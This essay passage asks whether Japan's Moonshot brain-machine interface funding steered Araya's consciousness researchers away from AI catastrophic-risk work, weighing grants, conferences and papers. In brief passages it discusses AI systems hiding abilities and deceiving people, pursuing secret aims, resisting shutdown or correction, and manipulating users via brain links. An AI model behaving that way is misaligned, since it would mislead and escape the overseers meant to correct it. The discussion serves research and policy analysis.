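The funding probably did little to turn consciousness researchers away from catastrophic-risk research. Kanai's project was far larger than any grant these researchers were likely to get for work on catastrophic risk, and it rewarded practical brain-machine interfaces. But there is little sign that they would have worked on catastrophic risk without it. Araya's visible work on AI safety began in 2023, more than two years into the project, and Moonshot paid for at least one of the resulting papers.

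The claim that the money turned them away holds only if four things are true:

- Moonshot offered these researchers much more money than they could get elsewhere.
- Its terms favoured human-AI integration.
- Without the money, the researchers would have worked on catastrophic risk.
- Because of the money, they did less of that work.

### What other money was there?

When the project began in December 2020, Japanese consciousness researchers could apply for ordinary public grants, which were much smaller. Kamitani's project on mental imagery received 197 million yen over about five years, or 3 percent of Kanai's 6.34 billion.

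The most obvious funders of work on catastrophic risk were foreign charities. One of the best known in Japan is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which grew out of the effective altruism movement. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants over 16 months, totalling 12.16 million dollars. The average grant was about 37,000 dollars, enough to support one person for several months but not to run a laboratory.

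Getting even that much from Japan is hard, according to Esa Koskinen in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, which would benefit from more funding, and spent about 120 hours looking into the finances of Japanese safety groups. Koskinen estimates that getting a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work. Most successful research grants last only six to 12 months, and visa, tax or banking rules stop some people from accepting foreign money at all. People close to Koskinen made 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and only very small ones for event venues succeeded.

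The Japanese government launched the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Koskinen reports that its funding rose from 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The larger sum exceeds the entire five-year budget of Kanai's project, but the institute has no grant program through which outside researchers could apply for a share.

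J-AISI (2026) shows 12 ministries and five public organisations taking part, with a council led by the Cabinet Office reviewing government policy. The institute has published guides to testing AI systems and an open-source testing tool. Koskinen says that it has not published an evaluation of any frontier model, and that government money for outside safety research comes mostly as NEDO contracts and computing subsidies, which suit companies better than charities. Araya is a company, so it may have had a better chance than the volunteer groups of getting this money.

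A more open effort began in autumn 2025, when about 60 people from industry, government and universities started to build safety tests for Japanese generative AI (Sekine 2026, *JAI-Trust*). The National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and J-AISI took over the project in fiscal 2026.

Britain now offers the catastrophic-risk funding that best matches these researchers' skills. Its AI Security Institute opened a fund called *The Alignment Project* in July 2025. The institute offers grants of up to a million pounds, and sometimes more, and asks for ideas from cognitive science and information theory. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at 27 million pounds. The fund would have interested someone like Oizumi, but it opened almost five years after the Moonshot project started.

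The table converts foreign sums at 150 yen to the dollar and 200 to the pound.

| Source | Yen | Period | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kanai's Moonshot project** | **6.34 billion** | **Five years from December 2020** | **Much of it went to implants, devices and outreach** |
| Kamitani's mental imagery grant | 197 million | 2020 to 2025 | One research topic |
| LTFF, all grants worldwide | 1.8 billion | January 2022 to April 2023 | Few of the grants could have gone to Japan |
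| J-AISI | 380 million, then 8.8 billion | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 supplementary budgets | Pays for the institute, not for outside grants |
| The Alignment Project | 5.4 billion | From July 2025 | Shared by at least 60 projects |

Domestic funding for independent work on consciousness and AI can be much smaller still. One crowdfunded project raised 1.93 million yen from 238 supporters. In a project update, *AIアライメントネットワークに記事を寄稿しました!*, Nishimoto describes an article on whether people and AI systems experience time in the same way.

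Moonshot offered far more money than the alternatives, especially before 2025. But most of the project's groups worked on something other than consciousness, so the 6.34 billion yen overstates the money that could have attracted consciousness researchers. Araya led four of the 24 tasks, which would have received about 1.06 billion yen over five years if the money had been split equally among the tasks. The true figure could be well above or below that, since JST has not published a breakdown by task.

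Moonshot funding also did not stop researchers from taking other grants. The researchmap profile of Hiroaki Hamada, a team leader at Araya, lists Moonshot funding from 2022 to 2026. It also lists several ordinary public research grants, three years of support from the Toyota Foundation for a program on technology and society, and a project with a defence research institute in late 2025.

### Did the terms favour integration?

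They favoured usable brain-machine interfaces, which in practice often meant adding AI. But the aim of connecting brains with AI came at least partly from Kanai's own plan, so Moonshot cannot be the only reason he pursued it.

The argument that the funding turned researchers away from catastrophic-risk research is stronger for those under him, because he controlled their budgets and the program rewarded practical use. A group leader who wanted to study whether AI systems resist shutdown would have had to explain how the work helped people control avatars.

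Still, nothing in the program's published terms prohibited such a study, and at least one paper shows that researchers could do some work of this kind with its funding. In April 2025, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues presented a way to see what individual parts of an image-recognition model do in *Decoding Vision Transformers*. Kanai was a co-author, and the paper acknowledges only one grant, the Moonshot grant for his project.

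The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. The model they studied has 48 layers, each with 16 "attention heads", which combine information from different parts of a picture. To find out what one head contributes, the researchers took its output for a real picture, *x*, and its output for random noise, *x*\*. They then calculated

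*x*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *x*\* + α(*x* − *x*\*)

with α set to 100, which greatly exaggerates whatever the head responded to in the real picture. They fed this into the rest of the model and gave every later component the output it would have had for noise, so that only the chosen head's direct contribution came through. An image generator turned the result into a picture that people could look at.

To check the method, the researchers pasted a flower onto a photograph and looked for heads whose pictures showed a flower. Switching off those heads moved the model's output back toward the original photograph more effectively than switching off random heads from the same layers. This suggests that the pictures reflect what the heads do, although the researchers used only eight photographs.

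Many safety researchers hope to use such methods to catch an AI system pursuing a hidden goal. But the paper is about understanding vision models and does not test anything dangerous. Moonshot could also plausibly have paid for it without an interest in safety, because the model it studies is a version of CLIP, which Yanagisawa's picture search relies on, and understanding it better could help with decoding. The paper is good evidence that the project left room for safety-related work, but it does little to show that the project supported catastrophic-risk research as such.

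### What would they have done without Moonshot?

This is the weakest part of the claim, because nothing in the earlier careers of the project's five consciousness researchers suggests that any of them was about to work on catastrophic risk.

Kanai came closest to catastrophic-risk research. He wrote *AI Startups and Society*, a set of undated slides, for Japan's communications ministry. The slides probably date from around 2018, since they describe international guidelines on the use of AI as still to come. In them, he wrote that Araya was developing conscious AI and aiming for general AI based on the principles of human intelligence. He said this research forced Araya to think about how AI might become general and how people should treat AI systems. He also asked the government to consider training people in the technical side of AI ethics and creating careers for them. One of his examples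 was inverse reinforcement learning, a method alignment researchers also study, in which an AI system infers people's values from their behavior.

Kanai was therefore interested in alignment before Moonshot, and might have worked on it more if the government had funded it. But the same slides describe conscious AI as one of Araya's main aims, and alignment only as a subject that deserved attention. Without Moonshot, the company would more likely have continued with conscious AI and consulting.

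Naotsugu Tsuchiya is a rough comparison. He worked with Oizumi on the colour study but does not appear among the leaders of Kanai's project, and he now leads the Qualia Structure program. His is only one case, but it gives no reason to think that Japanese consciousness researchers turned to catastrophic-risk research when Moonshot was not paying them.

However, consciousness researchers can work on catastrophic risk with little money. In *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024), Miyanishi and Mitani of CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, used integrated information theory to think about a superintelligent system that hides its abilities. They argued that if such a system can deceive people with its answers, researchers need to examine its internal states instead.

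Miyanishi and Mitani imagined a system that has an aim of its own as well as the one its developers set. They trained the language model GPT-2 both to predict text, which represented the developers' aim, and to raise Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, which represented the system's own. They found that the two measures were closely related. This shows that the aims can be compatible, but not that a model would develop a secret aim by itself, because the researchers supplied both.

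The experiment was preliminary and used one small model. A group at Araya could have run a similar one for a tiny fraction of its Moonshot budget, so lack of money does not explain why it didn't. Time may have been a bigger obstacle, particularly for Kanai, who managed the whole project.

### What did Araya do about AI safety?

Araya's best-documented early step was the Japan AI Alignment Conference, which it hosted in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023 with Conjecture, a British AI safety company. According to their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, it was meant to introduce Japanese AI researchers to the "AI control problem" and current alignment research. This counts as catastrophic-risk research as this reference defines it, or at least as an effort to start some.

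Besides sponsoring the event locally, Araya met with Conjecture every week for three months and chose the Japanese guests, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. On the first morning of the conference, Kanai discussed AI safety in Japan and the West with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, according to *JAC2023 Agenda*. Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* lists OpenAI, RIKEN and OMRON SINIC X among the organisations taking part.

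The LTFF gave Conjecture 72,827 dollars (about 11 million yen) for the event. Sixty-five people attended, 17 of them online. Nearly all the Japanese respondents to a survey said they had learned more about alignment, but the organisers ran the survey at the end of the weekend, so it is not strong evidence of a lasting effect. The event also led to some participants translating texts into Japanese, and to Araya hiring at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

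Kanai then helped found the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit. Koichi Takahashi, who chairs ALIGN, named Kanai as a cofounder and Ippei Fujisawa of Araya as a director in a June 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024). One slide dates the organisation to September 2024, three months after the talk. Since the group already had about 100 active members, this could be a mistake for 2023 or the date of a planned formal step.

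ALIGN ran webinars and study groups and planned what it described as the first Japanese-language introductory course on alignment. Takahashi also included artificial consciousness on ALIGN's map of alignment research, with a theory of consciousness by Kanai and Fujisawa as an example. By that classification, Kanai never had to choose between research on consciousness and research on catastrophic risk. But the classification is generous, because a theory of consciousness could help people decide how to treat AI systems without making any catastrophe less likely.

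The table lists what Araya and its staff are known to have done.

| Date | Activity | Known funding | Closeness to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Japan AI Alignment Conference | LTFF | Direct |
| By mid-2023 | At least one full-time alignment researcher hired | – | Depends on the work |
| By June 2024 | Kanai helps found ALIGN, with Fujisawa as a director | Very little in 2026 | Direct, in part |
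| October 2024 | ProcBench, a test of following instructions | – | Distant |
| April 2025 | Method for seeing inside vision models | Moonshot | Indirect |
| September 2025 | Hamada describes adjusting the "personality" of AI models | – | Indirect |

For *ProcBench* (2024), Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues wrote 5,520 problems that require care but no special knowledge. In one kind, a model must delete letters from a word one at a time and report every step. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model they tested, got every step right in half the problems, and in a third of those with 17 to 25 steps. The researchers rightly say that AI systems have to follow instructions to act as people intend. But a model that follows instructions well is also more useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones, so this work is closer to ordinary testing than to preventing a disaster.

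Hamada's work is closer to catastrophic-risk research. At a Tokyo panel reported in Le Wagon's *What does AI safety actually look like?*, he described finding the artificial neurons linked to traits such as honesty or narcissism, then strengthening or suppressing them. He compared this to how neuroscientists manipulate brain activity in animals. This may be the clearest case of someone at Araya applying neuroscience to alignment. His profile lists Moonshot among his funders but does not specify which of them, if any, paid for this research.

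It is hard to argue that Moonshot reduced Araya's safety work, since almost all of the company's known safety work dates from after the grant began. But Araya might have done more without the grant. From 2023 onward, people at the company knew about alignment and had contacts in the field, while the project kept many of them working on brain-machine interfaces until November 2025. If Moonshot diverted anyone, it probably did so in those years.

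The effect would have been limited, however. Of the people known to have done safety work at Araya, only Kanai had a long earlier career in consciousness science. Fujisawa trained in physics and Hamada in neuroscience. Nobody seems to have recorded whether Sasai or the others considered and rejected alignment research.

### Other explanations

The late arrival of AI safety work in Japan probably explains more than Moonshot does. Takahashi wrote that Japanese researchers and officials had discussed AI policy since about 2015 but concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright. Even in 2024 he saw relatively little attention to long-term risks and few Japanese alignment researchers. The LTFF's evaluator knew of very little earlier safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. According to Koskinen, AI safety meetings in Japan began in 2018 and became regular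 only after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. When Kanai applied to Moonshot in 2020, he would have had few colleagues in Japan to work with on catastrophic risk.

Language made this worse. Conjecture admitted its 2023 introductory talk was too quick and technical, and participants said "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese. But language is becoming less of an obstacle as machine translation improves. In a reply to Kadoi's *Why don’t we proceed with the discussion in Japanese and English*, a lawyer who helped found AI Safety Tokyo suggested that the real difficulty was how people presented the arguments. The lawyer suspected abstract arguments would never catch on in Japan, and recommended using concrete situations to make the same points.

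Some people also point to culture. Kadoi, a Japanese member of the community, noticed that people in Japanese discussions expected humans to be able to form an affinity with AI and robots, as characters do in some animated science fiction. At the conference, a senior RIKEN researcher said that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but that living alongside one seemed possible. Someone who believes this has less reason to study control and more to study how people and machines relate.

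Conjecture went much further and attributed the attitude to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, which supposedly lead people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and well-behaved by default. That is a lot for visitors to conclude from a weekend conference and a few earlier trips. Koskinen, who works in Japan, thinks Japanese culture also values caution with technology and that people would be fairly easy to persuade. Culture may explain why consciousness and coexistence seemed natural subjects, but it cannot explain why Japan set up a safety institute in 2024.

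Araya also had to earn money. Kanai told the communications ministry that his company helped businesses adopt AI and could grow only if AI use spread. He worried that "inappropriate" talk of an AI threat would make useful AI harder to introduce. That gave Araya a reason to be careful about publicising catastrophic risk, with or without Moonshot, though Kanai still hosted a conference on the subject some years later. A business with salaries to pay would also have financial reasons to want a five-year government project, regardless of how it weighed integration against safety.

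That project was available because the government chose to fund avatars as industrial policy, to ease the labour shortage. This did not require anyone to be hostile to safety research. On this reading, the government's priorities mattered more than any pressure on individual researchers. The government offered billions of yen for avatars in 2020 and does not seem to have offered similar funding for catastrophic risk until several years later.

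Even a small part of that money could have made a difference. Koskinen estimates that Japan's safety groups, apart from J-AISI, need another $2.1 million (about 315 million yen) for 2027, a quarter of what Kanai's project received in an average year. Koskinen is asking for the money, but the estimate still suggests how little the field has. The field held about 80 events in a year and had dozens of volunteer researchers, but only the equivalent of two and a half paid full-time staff. ALIGN had almost no budget.

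### Could joining people with AI keep them in control?

Some people think that integrating humans with AI is a way to achieve safety, whereas this section has so far treated the two as alternatives. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for founding Neuralink, arguing that people need a faster connection to AI to avoid being left behind.

The argument is roughly that AI systems will work much faster than people, so someone who supervises them through a screen and keyboard will see only a small part of what they do, and often too late. A direct link between brain and computer would let the supervisor take in more and respond sooner. People could then keep directing very capable systems instead of handing decisions over to them.

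Kanai has supported part of this. In JST's dialogue with Matsushima, he called language a weak point of human communication because reading and listening are slow. He thought direct links with AI and other brains could enhance human intelligence. But he presented these links as a way to understand more, not as a way to control AI.

People at the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) use similar language for a social kind of joining that needs no electrodes. Takahashi included a "harmonious society as a complex Human-AI hybrid system" among the aims of alignment. In January 2026, ALIGN launched a group on "intelligence symbiosis", whose manifesto calls for people and AI to protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. Joining people and AI in this way depends on solving the original alignment problem, which is to make AI systems that want to live well with people, or at least behave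 as if they do.

The brain link has a more basic difficulty, which is that communication takes up only part of the time people need to make a decision. Suppose a manager spends 10 seconds reading a request from an AI agent and 40 seconds thinking about it. If a brain link made the reading instantaneous, the decision would still take 40 seconds, so the manager would be only 1.25 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If *f* is the share of time spent on communication and the link makes that part *s* times faster, then

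overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Even if communication took 90 percent of the manager's time, a perfect link would make the manager at most ten times as fast. A speedup of tens of thousands of times, the low end of the range Kanai suggested, would require communication to take more than 99.99 percent of the manager's time.

Today's brain links are also slower than the methods they would replace. The EEG decoder in Araya's latest robot arm provides only about 0.12 bits per choice at its offline accuracy, and even the best speech implants are roughly half as fast as ordinary conversation. Kanai said in the dialogue that the accuracy of non-surgical methods was "far from sufficient", and he found it hard to see an essential everyday need for avatars controlled by such signals.

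Supporters can reply that the technology will improve, and that a supervisor does not always need to send much information. "Stop" may be the most important command, and it takes a single bit. But a healthy person can send it by pressing a button. The reply is strongest for people who cannot move, because a brain-machine interface could give them control they would otherwise lack.

AI could also reduce the thinking required of users by predicting what they probably want and asking only for approval. This is how Araya's robot arm does so much with so little input. But the user may stop making the decisions. If the AI's suggestions are right 99 times out of 100, someone who approves them all without looking will also be right 99 times, and their record will look like that of a careful supervisor. Designers can slow the system down before serious actions and insert a few deliberately wrong suggestions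 to see whether the user notices. Both precautions sacrifice some of the speed that was supposed to justify the link.

A closer connection would also make manipulation easier. Hamada considers the most dangerous AI system to be one that is "very friendly and soft" while it tries to influence its user. A system that could read its user's brain activity would learn which arguments worked, and one that could also stimulate the brain might change the user's mood directly. Besides the firm rules that Kanai wants, engineers could build devices that only read brain signals. This would rule out direct stimulation, but an AI system could still use the readings to choose its words.

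How much integration helps with safety depends on the kind of AI. Sending commands faster will not make a system obey if it resists correction. A screen is usually good enough for a system that accepts correction and can wait for an answer. A brain link would help most when a system accepts correction but has to act before people can instruct it through a screen, if they can decide what they want in time.
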